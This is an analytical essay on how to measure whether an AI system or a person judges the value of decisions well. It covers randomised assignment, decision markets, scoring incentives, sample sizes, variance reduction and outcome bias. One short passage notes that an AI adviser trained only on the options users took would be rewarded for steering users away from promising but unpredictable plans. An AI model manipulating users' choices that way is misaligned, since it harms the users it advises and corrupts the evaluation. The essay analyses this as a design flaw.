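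The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The heads group was only about a quarter of a point happier than the tails group, which is 2.15 multiplied by the 11-percentage-point difference in behaviour. The formula attributes that whole gap to the roughly one person in nine whose decision the coin changed. Estimates for single questions are even less precise. Quitting a job appears to raise happiness by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so values from about 0.7 to 9.7 are compatible with the data.

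Levitt discusses several other weaknesses. The participants were mostly young, male, highly educated fans of his books and podcast. Fewer people answered the six-month survey than the two-month one, and those who had obeyed the coin were more likely to reply. He calculates that this could account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and 25–30% at six. The happiness result would be most at risk if happy people were more likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. He found no sign of this for important decisions, but his check used only about 100 to 150 people in each group at six months. It could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, which would matter because the gap between heads and tails was so small. The study also uses reported happiness to measure how well a decision turned out, which is a choice about values.

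### Grading advisers with random assignment

The same kind of coin can grade advisers. For each case, every judge records a recommendation before the toss. The coin then assigns one of the options, and someone later measures the value of the result. If the recommendation matches the assignment, the result shows what following that judge's advice would have produced. The organiser can estimate the average value of following all of a judge's advice with *inverse-probability weighting*:

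estimate = average over all cases of (outcome × 1 if the recommendation matched the assignment, else 0) ÷ (probability of that assignment)

Suppose a fair coin decides the assignment in each of 100 cases. Judge one's recommendation matches the assignment in 50 cases, and the outcomes in those cases have a total value of 30. Dividing by the probability of 0.5 gives 60, and averaging over all 100 cases gives 0.60. Judge two's recommendation also matches in 50 cases, with a total value of 27, so her estimate is 27 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.54. On this evidence, following judge one would have produced 0.06 more value per case than following judge two.

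Dividing by the probability makes up for the cases in which the coin assigned a different option from the one the judge recommended. If the recommended option has probability *p* of being assigned, the case contributes Y/*p* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. Its average contribution is *p* × Y/*p* = Y, the value of the recommended option. This works even if the coin isn't fair. If a hospital gives the usual treatment 80% of the time and the alternative 20% of the time, a case in which the judge recommended the alternative and the patient received it counts five times.

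Cases where the two judges agreed add the same amount to both totals, so the whole difference between 30 and 27 comes from cases where they disagreed. If there were only a few of those, one lucky result could account for the difference.

This method suits a comparison between AI and people because neither judge needs authority over the decisions and both can be graded on the same cases. A third judge can be added later if it has had no access to the results. The main restriction is ethical. People usually accept a coin toss only when the choice is close, as Levitt's volunteers did, so the comparison covers close decisions and we may learn little about whether a judge occasionally makes a terrible recommendation.

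When decisions aren't made by coin flip, analysts have to estimate the probability of each choice from past decisions. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) addresses this problem for bail, where the task is to estimate from historical data alone how many defendants would miss court if judges followed an algorithm's recommendations. If judges acted on facts that the records omit, both the estimated probabilities and the estimated risks will be wrong. If the law rules out release for some defendants, their probability of release is zero, and weighting cannot supply the missing outcomes.

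### Markets conditional on a decision

Some economists hope to avoid the counterfactual by making each bet depend on the decision. Traders in one market bet on a company's share price in six months if the board fires the chief executive, and traders in a second market bet on the price if the board keeps him. The board can compare the two prices before it decides. Once it does, the organiser refunds every bet in the market for the choice it rejected. The remaining bets resolve on the actual share price, so nobody has to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Hanson's *futarchy*, a proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs, uses such markets to choose policies. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy wrote up, he guessed that starting such markets for the chief executives of the Fortune 500 would cost about $1 million.

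The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices show what people expect if the board fires the chief executive, which may differ from what firing him would cause. In Dynomight's example, the chief executive is Elon Musk, and traders have heard a rumour that the chair of Tesla's board wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company as well.

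Here is an invented example of how far this can distort a price. Suppose the shares will be worth 100 if the chief executive stays, and firing him adds 5. There is a 10% chance that the chair is hostile. A hostile chair will certainly fire him and then do 40 points of damage, while a chair who isn't hostile fires him 10% of the time. If he is fired, the chance that the chair is hostile is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.09), or about 53%, so traders should expect a price of 105 − 0.53 × 40, or about 84. The price in the market for keeping him is 100. A board that follows the prices will keep him, although firing him would raise the value by 5 whatever the chair's motives. The blogger credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the earliest general statement of the problem they know of.

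Choosing the option with the higher price doesn't fully solve the problem. In Dynomight's second example, the organiser will flip whichever of two coins has the more expensive contract, and pay the contract's owners a dollar if it lands heads. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to land the same way every time, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is the better choice given what traders know. But if someone is likely to find out how coin B is rigged before trading ends, its contract is worth nearly a dollar, because if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its owners will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders bid the price of coin B well above that of coin A. The prices became correct once the organiser revealed how coin B was rigged.

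Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices are biased in such cases. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision-makers use it to decide. To prevent this, he would let insiders trade so that prices reflect what they know, and would announce the time of the decision just beforehand. If the date is uncertain, he would hold a market at each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. This seems a good answer where an organiser can control the timing. It is harder to apply to a government or a board whose members keep learning new information and have reasons not to trade on it.

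In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise have adopted, because randomly skipping a good change does less harm than randomly imposing a bad one. A reader pointed out that bets would then have to be conditional on a random rejection, since ordinary rejections still carry information about the proposal. With that correction, the method allows a fair comparison, but only for proposals that the system was going to accept.

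The dispute matters for grading judges as well as for making decisions. A forecaster can do well in conditional markets by guessing what the people in charge know, without understanding what the options cause. An AI system with a good record in these markets might only be good at guessing what boards and ministries know, so its record would be a weak reason to let it choose for them.

### Why every option needs a chance

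Dynomight adds an impossibility result for markets that refund all bets when the final price falls below a cut-off. Two traders may agree about everything that will happen if the bets stand, and disagree only about what would happen if the organiser refunded them. Under any payout rule, they expect the same return from the same bid, so they have no reason to bid differently, even though they disagree about the option's expected value. Therefore, no payout rule can make traders always reveal their estimates of that value.

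Chen, Kash and colleagues analyse the corresponding problem for experts whose forecasts guide a decision in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Ordinary scoring rules reward an expert for stating her true beliefs when her forecast does not affect events. When her forecast guides a decision, only the forecast for the chosen action is scored, so she may gain by steering the choice towards an action that is easy to predict.

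Suppose an expert thinks that option A has a 10% chance of success and option B a 50% chance. Her penalty is again the squared difference between forecast and result. If she is honest, the decision-maker chooses B, and she expects a penalty of 0.25. If she claims that B has only a 5% chance, the decision-maker chooses A, and she expects a penalty of 0.09. Lying lowers her expected penalty but leads to the worse choice, and there is no evidence against her forecast for B because nobody tries it.

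Chen and her co-authors solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. Suppose the decision-maker takes the apparently better option 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. The division cancels these probabilities, so the expert's expected penalty is the sum of her expected penalties on both forecasts, whichever option looks better. If she reports honestly, that sum is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. If she claims 5% for B, it is about 0.54, so she can no longer gain by steering the decision.

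This requires the decision-maker to knowingly choose the worse-looking option one time in twenty. It also makes the expert's score very uneven, because a forecast about the less likely option gets a weight of twenty when the decision-maker tries that option. A chance of 1% would make such choices rarer but raise the weight to a hundred.

AI advisers can also have an incentive to steer. If a developer trained one on the accuracy of its forecasts, using only the options that users went on to take, the training would reward it for talking users out of promising but unpredictable plans.

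If the decision-maker doesn't need the forecasts themselves, it is simpler to ask a single expert only for a recommendation, as Chen, Kash and colleagues consider in a later article. An expert who receives a fixed share of the resulting value does best by recommending the option she thinks most valuable, and paying her requires no counterfactual. All of these schemes become harder to run when the expert has a stake in the decision. Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows that such an expert usually has a reason to misreport, and proposes payments that offset the stake. The decision-maker can set them accurately only by knowing what the stake is worth to the expert.

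### Forecasts that bring about their own results

A forecast of value can also change the outcome it describes. Suppose a judge rates a research project 20 out of 100, its funder responds by withdrawing most of the money, and the project achieves 15. Had the judge given it 80, the project might have kept its funding and achieved 75. Both forecasts miss by 5 points, so they receive the same score for accuracy, even though the lower one led to an outcome 60 points worse.

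Unlike in the bail problem, where the missing results never existed, the result here exists, but the rating helped to produce it. A forecast can also prevent the result it predicts. If a judge warns that a plan will end in disaster and the planners fix it in time, the forecast looks wrong because they acted on it.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* bases a criticism of futarchy on the fact that a market that makes decisions affects the event people bet on, while an ordinary prediction market doesn't. Randomisation can help here too. In the funding example, the foundation could keep some ratings sealed until the projects end, or fund a random share of projects in full whatever their rating. If projects rated 20 do as well as projects rated 80 when both are fully funded, any accuracy the ratings had came from their effect on funding. Sealing the ratings removes that effect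 only if the judge can't influence funding in other ways, such as by publishing a review.

### Decisions that happen only once

Many of the decisions that people most want to judge, such as a country joining a currency union or a company merging with its rival, happen once, and no one would make them at random. No second country differs only in that choice, so the only available value for Y(B) is someone's estimate, a *judged counterfactual*. Hanson's historians would already have to make such an estimate when they judged how influential a scholar should have been.

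A judged counterfactual can be much better than a guess. Historians can find out which alternatives the decision-makers had, what resources were available, and what happened to similar countries that chose differently. With this evidence, they can often rule out the more hopeful accounts of the other option. For example, if a government rejected a railway when it had neither the money nor the engineers to build it, then building it was never a real option.

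Such an estimate can show which option was better only if the value of the chosen option falls outside the estimated range. Suppose the chosen option turned out to be worth 60, and historians think the alternative would have been worth between 20 and 50. The choice was better anywhere in that range, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If their range is 40 to 75, they can't say which option was better. The method therefore usually can't settle close choices. It also usually can't settle cases that depend on a long chain of events. If a story about the other option has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story is about 33% likely (0.8 to the power of 5).

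An organiser who refunds the bet whenever the range is too wide will avoid many arbitrary verdicts. But most of the remaining decisions will be ones with large, obvious differences, on which a poor judge may do nearly as well as a good one.

An organiser can test how well a panel makes these estimates by using cases where the answer is known, such as a finished randomised trial. The organiser could show the panel everything about the treated group and its past, ask how that group would have fared without the treatment, and compare the panel's estimate with the control group's results. A panel that does this well deserves some trust on decisions that resemble the trials, such as whether to start a new welfare programme, and rather less on decisions about a merger or a war.

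The panel's estimate of Y(B), the outcome under B, is still a forecast, like the one in dispute. If a panel decides that an AI system was wrong to prefer B, it has compared an observed result with its own estimate of an unobserved one, and the system's estimate may have been better. Using another AI system to estimate the unobserved result does not solve this problem, particularly if both systems learned from the same histories.

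## How many outcomes are needed to tell judgement from luck?

Some forecasts need no counterfactual because they concern a quantity that anyone can look up later. A single result can still be poor evidence about the forecaster. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known bet of this kind. Simon expected growing populations to find new supplies and substitutes, making raw materials cheaper in the long run. Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb*, expected scarcity.

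Ehrlich and two colleagues chose a $1,000 basket split equally among chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If its price after inflation was higher ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to the website Human Progress. The basket's real price had fallen by 36%, or $360 in 1980 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by roughly 60% over the decade, so that was about $576 in 1990 dollars.

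Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet between Simon and Ehrlich from every possible starting year between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year periods, with an average return of 10.5%, and 59.0% of the 83 periods of 25 years, with an average return of 13.8%. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for him. They conclude that Simon "may have been right or merely lucky".

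Those 98 periods are much weaker evidence than 98 separate bets, because consecutive periods share nine of their ten years, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. If prices were equally likely to rise or fall, Ehrlich would win six or more decades in ten about 38% of the time. An earlier study, quoted by Kiel and colleagues, found that Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century. So the price history refutes the idea that Simon's win reflected a law of economics, but it doesn't show that prices usually rise.

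Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, replied by measuring the working time needed to buy each metal, which is its price divided by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers. On this measure, with data up to 2019, Simon would have won 54.2% of the ten-year periods. They then removed the war years, because the contract had a war clause, and Simon's share rose to 69.9% of the remaining 73 periods.

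Either Simon or Ehrlich can be shown to have won the bet by a respectable way of counting. Measuring prices in working time is reasonable if the question is whether people can afford more metal. Removing the war years is harder to defend. Pooley and Tupy describe a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on one particular day in September 1990. Yet they exclude the years of Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror, even though they say the country last declared war in 1941.

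How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on how confident the two men were, because a single outcome can count heavily against a confident forecast but does little to separate two cautious ones. The bet did not require either man to state a probability. Say Simon's theory gave prices a 65% chance of falling over a decade and Ehrlich's gave them 35%. Simon's win then favours his theory by 65 to 35, so a spectator who had thought the theories equally likely should now give Simon's a probability of 65%. It would take five such wins in a row, in separate decades, to bring that above 95%. If Ehrlich's theory had instead given a fall only a 5% chance, the same result would favour Simon's by 13 to 1.

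More bets on metals would not have settled the larger dispute either. In Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich*, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that prices were only a convenient, imperfect stand-in for scarcity and living standards. He says metal prices rose in later years because China and India were getting richer, the opposite of what Ehrlich had predicted. Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on terms for a rematch, and Simon declined the one Ehrlich offered in 1995.

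### How noise hides a difference in skill

Comparing many pairs of options gives more evidence of a judge's skill than a single bet does. But outcome noise, the part of each result that the option's expected value does not explain, brings the scores of good and poor judges closer together. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Let one option in each pair have an expected value that is higher by *d*. Each realised outcome is the option's expected value plus noise, which is independent for the two options and follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The difference between the two outcomes then has an average of *d* and a variance of *s*² + *s*², so its standard deviation is *s*√2. The better option turns out better whenever this difference is above zero, which has the probability

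*q* = Φ(*d* ÷ (*s*√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. If *d* is a fifth of *s*, then *q* = Φ(0.141), or about 0.556. The worse option therefore comes out ahead in 44% of cases.

A judge with true accuracy *a* can agree with the outcome in two ways. She can be right when the better option wins, or wrong when the worse option wins:

agreement = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) = 0.5 + (2*q* − 1)(*a* − 0.5)

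When *q* is 0.556, 2*q* − 1 is about 0.11, so a judge's measured advantage over a coin flip is about a ninth of its true size. A judge who picks the better option 70% of the time agrees with 52.2% of outcomes, one who picks it 80% of the time agrees with 53.4%, and a perfect judge agrees with 55.6%.

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when some of the labels in their data are wrong. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the example of eight web pictures labelled as chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that correctly picks out the four dogs scores 50% against those labels. They show that true and measured error are linearly related when every kind of labelling mistake is equally likely. If the correct label is also still the most common one, the model with the lowest measured error has the lowest true error, given enough data.

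Both results assume that noise is equally likely to reverse a result whether or not the judge was right. This assumption fails when cases differ in difficulty. Suppose the options are far apart in half the cases (*d* = 2*s*, so *q* is 0.92) and close in the other half (*d* = 0.2*s*). Judge one is right in 90% of the clear cases and 60% of the close ones, or 75% overall. Judge two is right in 70% of the clear cases and 90% of the close ones, or 80% overall. Although judge two is more accurate, judge two agrees with only 61% of outcomes, compared with 67% for judge one.

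That reversal may be welcome, since a mistake between options that are far apart loses more value than a mistake between nearly equal ones. But it shows that agreement with outcomes depends on more than accuracy. An organiser who wants to know how often each judge picks the better option has to compare the judges separately on close and clear cases.

### Counting the disagreements

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two judges who rate the same cases. Like the coin-toss comparison of advisers, it depends only on the cases where they disagree. If the judges are equally good, each should be right in about half of these cases, as *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains.

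The number of disagreements needed depends on *p*, the share that the better judge wins. Two conventions fix the rest. If the judges are really equal, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time, and if they differ by the assumed amount, it should detect this 80% of the time (its power). These give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84:

disagreements needed = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5)]²

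If the better judge wins 55% of the disagreements, the organiser needs about 780 of them. Judges who disagree on a fifth of cases would have to rate about 3,900 cases to produce that many. If the better judge wins 60%, about 194 disagreements are enough, which would take about 970 cases. Halving the better judge's margin above 50% quadruples the number of disagreements needed.

We can use the noise calculation to find which values of *p* to expect. If the judges with true accuracies of 80% and 70% disagree on a fifth of cases, the better one is truly right in 75% of the disagreements. Noise then moves the measured share towards 50%. The table assumes that the organiser can see how both options turned out.

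| Gap between the options | Better option turns out better | 80% judge agrees with outcome | 70% judge agrees with outcome | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2*s* | 55.6% | 53.4% | 52.2% | 12,400 |
| 0.5*s* | 63.8% | 58.3% | 55.5% | 2,000 |
| *s* | 76.0% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 570 |
| 2*s* | 92.1% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 210 |
| No noise | 100% | 80% | 70% | 145 |

Most clients would care about the difference between these judges. Without noise, 145 cases would usually be enough to detect it, but when the options are close, it takes more than 12,000. An organiser who sees only the chosen option's result, as is usual, needs even more.

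Far fewer cases are needed when the judges all rate the same ones. If each judge rated a separate set, the first row would require about 31,000 cases per judge. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch complains that a leading comparison of AI and human forecasters no longer has this advantage because the human forecasts are two years old and the AI systems now answer different questions. He writes for Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, but his statistical point is sound.

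A stated probability gives more information per question than a simple choice does, but it still takes many questions to tell judgement from luck. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation that compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with noisier ones. With 100 independent questions, even a fairly large difference in performance reached statistical significance less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

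Two published rules of thumb differ by a factor of ten, but they can both be right because they are for different tasks. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project forecasting tournament, says around 100 questions are enough to separate consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to separate a good forecaster from a great one.

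A small pilot study is a risky basis for deciding how many outcomes to collect. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* compared AI systems' diagnoses of the same intensive-care patients. In its pilot of 30 cases, a specialised model scored 72% and the best general model 54%, and the researchers used this 18-point gap to calculate that they needed 156 cases. But they also report that the pilot's disagreements split seven to four, which is a gap of only 10 points in 30 cases. Detecting a gap of that size at their threshold would take about 440 cases, and a seven-to-four split is also quite compatible with no difference between the models.

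Outcomes also tend to arrive a few at a time over several years, and people will want to check the scores before all the outcomes are known. If an organiser runs a standard significance test at the 5% level after each new outcome and stops as soon as it shows a difference, luck will produce a false winner much more than 5% of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* describes a method that allows continuous checking. Without it, the organiser should fix the number of cases in advance and run the test only when all their outcomes are known.

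### What "about as reliable" has to mean

Barnett claimed that AI systems would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people. Failing to find a difference between the two is weak support for this claim if the study is small, because small studies often miss real differences. Suppose two judges rate 100 cases and disagree on 20, and the better judge has a 60% chance of winning each disagreement. One of them must win at least 15 of the 20 for the difference to be significant, so the study will find no significant difference about 87% of the time.

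The remedy is to state a margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as "about as reliable". The organiser then calculates a range of plausible differences from the results and accepts the claim only if the whole range lies inside the margin. A small study produces a wide range, so it can't pass. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, for example, sets a margin of 5% for comparing a dental scanner with X-rays. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a related test, with limits fixed in advance, to check whether a language model's behaviour has stayed the same.

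If two judges are equally good but disagree on a fifth of cases, it takes about 630 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that one is no more than 5 points worse than the other. For a margin of 2 points, it takes about 3,900.

The margin must also account for the difference between true accuracy and agreement with outcomes. When the options are only 0.2*s* apart, a perfect judge agrees with 55.6% of outcomes and a coin toss with 50%, so a bet that allowed a shortfall of 6 points in agreement would rate a coin toss about as reliable as a perfect judge. To allow a shortfall of 5 points in true accuracy, the organiser would have to set the margin at about 0.56 points of agreement, and would need roughly 50,000 cases to show that the judges were within it. Few people have 50,000 comparable decisions, so the bet has to use options that are further apart or outcomes that are less noisy.

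The margin depends on how much harm mistakes do, so statistics can't supply it. One reader of *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to see in 100 questions. It probably doesn't matter for a single choice of restaurant, but for a hospital that takes the same advice 50,000 times a year, a one-percentage-point difference means 500 more wrong choices.

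### When a few cases carry the total

So far every case has counted equally. In many fields the value of decisions has *heavy tails*, meaning that a small share of cases accounts for most of the total. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund at the US Agency for International Development, is a well-documented example. The economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer wrote in Khaleej Times that nine of the 41 innovations DIV funded in its first two years reached more than a million people. A handful of "superstar" projects produced most of the benefits. Results were also concentrated in a market for the impact of small charitable grants.

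Suppose two judges face the same 100 choices, of which 99 are worth 1 to get right and one is worth 1,000. The first judge gets 79 of the ordinary choices right but misses the large one, for a gain of 79. The second gets 59 ordinary choices and the large one right, for a gain of 1,059. The first judge gets more choices right, 79 to 60, but the second produces over thirteen times as much value. That lead comes from a single case, so the comparison is hardly better evidence about value than the metals bet.

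Larger samples improve an estimate only slowly when rare cases account for most of the value. If one case in a hundred is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, the true average is about 11. But a random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing no large case, in which case its average is exactly 1. The same arithmetic applies to terrible recommendations. A judge who makes one in every 50 cases on average still has a 13% chance of making none in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases without a terrible recommendation.

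Kremer, who was DIV's scientific director, avoids some of these difficulties with a lower bound. In slides published by the International Economic Association (2023), he compares the benefits of a few innovations that reached many people with the cost of the whole portfolio, and counts the other innovations as worth nothing. For instance, DIV put $430,000 into affordable reading glasses, and distributors later supplied 6.8 million pairs. A trial had found that glasses raised tea-pickers' productivity by 22%, and Kremer assumes only half that gain. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, reports that by this approach the early portfolio returned at least $17 in social benefit for each dollar.

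This is good evidence that the portfolio was worth its cost, provided that the large projects would not have grown as much without the fund. But it can't be used to rank two funds. Kremer warns in his slides that bounds can't be compared, because a fund with a lower bound of 5 may have produced more than a fund with a lower bound of 17. The same problem would arise in comparing two judges of value.

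Before any forecasts are made, an organiser can pick out the cases whose value might turn out to be very large, and later check all of those along with a random sample of the rest. Inverse-probability weighting then keeps the average correct. This is better than capping the value of each case, say at 50, which would make the averages much steadier but give little credit to a judge whose skill lies in spotting the rare project worth 1,000.

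### When one event decides many cases

The calculations above also treat every case as a separate piece of evidence. Metal prices tend to fall together in a recession, so Ehrlich's five metals were never five tests of his view. If every pair among *n* cases has a correlation of *r*, the sample is worth only

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 cases and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 9. With a million cases it is still only 10.

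Only correlation in the margin by which one judge beats the other matters, so a shock that harms every option equally does not distort the comparison. A shock can mislead when the judges differ systematically. If an AI system usually prefers companies that export and a human adviser usually prefers companies that sell at home, a fall in the currency could decide hundreds of their disagreements in the AI system's favour. The record would appear to contain many separate tests, but those results would all depend on one change in the exchange rate. Kedrosky's count for the Simon–Ehrlich bet, which Marginal Revolution quotes, shows the same pattern. Simon wins eight of the ten bets that start in the 1980s and only four of the ten that start in the 1990s.

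People who test language models often overlook such links, for example between several questions about one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating uncertainty from groups of related questions, and *evalci* (2026), a software library, automates this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a difference reported as two standard errors from zero is actually 0.8 to 1.2 standard errors away, and luck could easily produce a difference that small.

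A practical way to test judges of value is to spread the cases over many years, places and kinds of decision, and to treat all cases that share a shock as one group. Ten thousand decisions from one country in one year may be less useful for telling judgement from luck than 500 from 50 countries over ten years.

### Subtracting luck

Poker researchers found another way to deal with noise. A strong player can lose for weeks because of the cards. In 2015 the poker program Claudico lost to professionals over 80,000 hands by a margin that players consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that estimates how much each piece of luck was worth and subtracts that from the score.

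For each chance event, such as the dealing of a card, the method uses a rough estimate of how good each possible position is for the player. It works out the average of these estimates before the card, weighted by the known odds, and subtracts the estimate for the position that the card produced. It then adds this correction to the player's result:

corrected result = actual result + sum over chance events of (average estimated value before − estimated value after)

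Suppose a player has bet everything on a pot of 100 and, with one card to come, has an 80% chance of winning. Her raw result will be 100 or 0. If the estimates are right, her average result, calculated before the card is dealt, is 80. The corrected result is 100 + (80 − 100) = 80 if she wins and 0 + (80 − 0) = 80 if she loses, so the correction removes all the luck of the last card.

The estimates don't have to be right. If they wrongly put a win at 90 and a loss at 10, the average before the card is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. The corrected result is 84 after a win and 64 after a loss. These still average 80 at the true odds, but are now 20 apart instead of 100. Each correction averages zero, so bad estimates leave more noise in the score but don't favour either player, which is what *unbiased* means here.

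Good poker players also make some choices at random, such as whether to bluff. If researchers know a player's strategy, they can treat these choices as further chance events. They can also average over the other cards she might have held, since her opponent couldn't see them and would have acted in the same way. In tests on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues found that using all of these methods reduced the standard deviation by 68%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by about 90%, and researchers need about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

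Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used the method in *DeepStack* to evaluate their poker program of the same name, which played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. The program won by 492 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, more than four standard deviations from zero. The correction lowered this margin to 486, so DeepStack had been slightly lucky. It also cut the standard deviation by 85%, which put the corrected margin more than 20 standard deviations from zero. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a thirtyfold reduction in variance in tests of language models, so its 5,000 hands gave as much precision as 150,000 uncorrected ones. Playing 150,000 hands would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each version tested.

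The correction can reverse the result of an experiment. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, finished its experiment against professionals behind on chips, but the corrected results showed that it was the stronger player. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that conclusion but use the experiment's data to show how someone could cheat by choosing the value estimates after seeing the hands. One set of estimates made every player appear to win by an enormous margin, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Other sets let them show, at overwhelming levels of significance, either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. The estimates are safe to use only if researchers fix them before seeing the results.

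The method requires known odds, such as the chance of drawing an ace, and most real decisions lack them. Nobody knows whether the recession that sank a business plan had a 10% or a 40% chance when the adviser recommended the plan, and her defenders and critics will give different answers. In the example of the pot, an analyst who thought the chance of winning was 60% would correct both results to 60. That score would have no noise but would be wrong by 20 every time. Correcting for luck with disputed odds brings the original disagreement about probabilities back into the score. Real decisions also rarely come with a full list of the chance events that mattered or a record of what the decision-maker would have done in other circumstances.

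An organiser who assigns options by coin toss knows the odds of each assignment. Before the toss, she can record a prediction of each case's result from facts already available, such as a patient's health on admission. The toss makes these predictions equal on average for the two options, so subtracting them from the results doesn't favour either one. Under a formula that Kim and Sandholm give for such corrections, predictions that correlate at 0.7 with the results can reduce the variance by 49%, so she needs about half as many cases. But this removes only the luck that could be predicted from facts available before the decision, and a recession that starts the following year would still affect the score.

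## Does knowing the outcome distort how a decision is judged?

When nobody knows the odds well enough to correct for luck by formula, an organiser can ask a panel to read about a decision afterwards and rate how good it was, given what the decision-maker knew. But the panel usually also knows how the decision turned out, and this changes the rating. People tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well than when it turns out badly, which is called outcome bias.

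### The same decision with two endings

The classic evidence is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The man recovers in one version and dies in another, and the two versions are otherwise identical.

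The students were told to judge the thinking behind the decision. They rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the success higher in 44% of cases and the failure higher in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

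Three more experiments used similar ratings:

| Experiment | Participants | Decisions | Scale | Average gain from a good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |

These gains range from about 5% to 17% of the width of the scale.

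A participant reading a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out. In the third experiment, there was no such hidden information because a fair roulette wheel decided each result. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he chose the $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So learning how the rejected option would have turned out can also bias evaluators.

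In the fourth experiment, participants also predicted the doctor's future competence on a 100-point scale, and their predictions were 3.4 points higher when the outcome was good. Participants read that other staff would operate, so the outcome was not evidence of the doctor's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey included only people who said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students saw only one outcome. They imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the classmate drew a red card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate tried each deck once. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing, and 20 became less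 willing.

For about half of the students, the better decision was the one that lost. If the classmate began with the unknown deck, drawing a red card was a reason to stay with it and drawing a black card was a reason to switch. The classmate switched in both cases, but students still thought more highly of the one who had won.

Most participants in the fourth experiment said afterwards that outcomes should not count, but many of them thought outcomes had influenced them anyway. Baron and Hershey had also asked the last eight people in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still favoured decisions that ended well. Two of the eight thought they had counted the outcome anyway. Four believed they had ignored it, but all four had given higher ratings to successes. Some people in the fourth experiment or its pilot defended counting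 outcomes. One seemed to treat luck as a skill, writing that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

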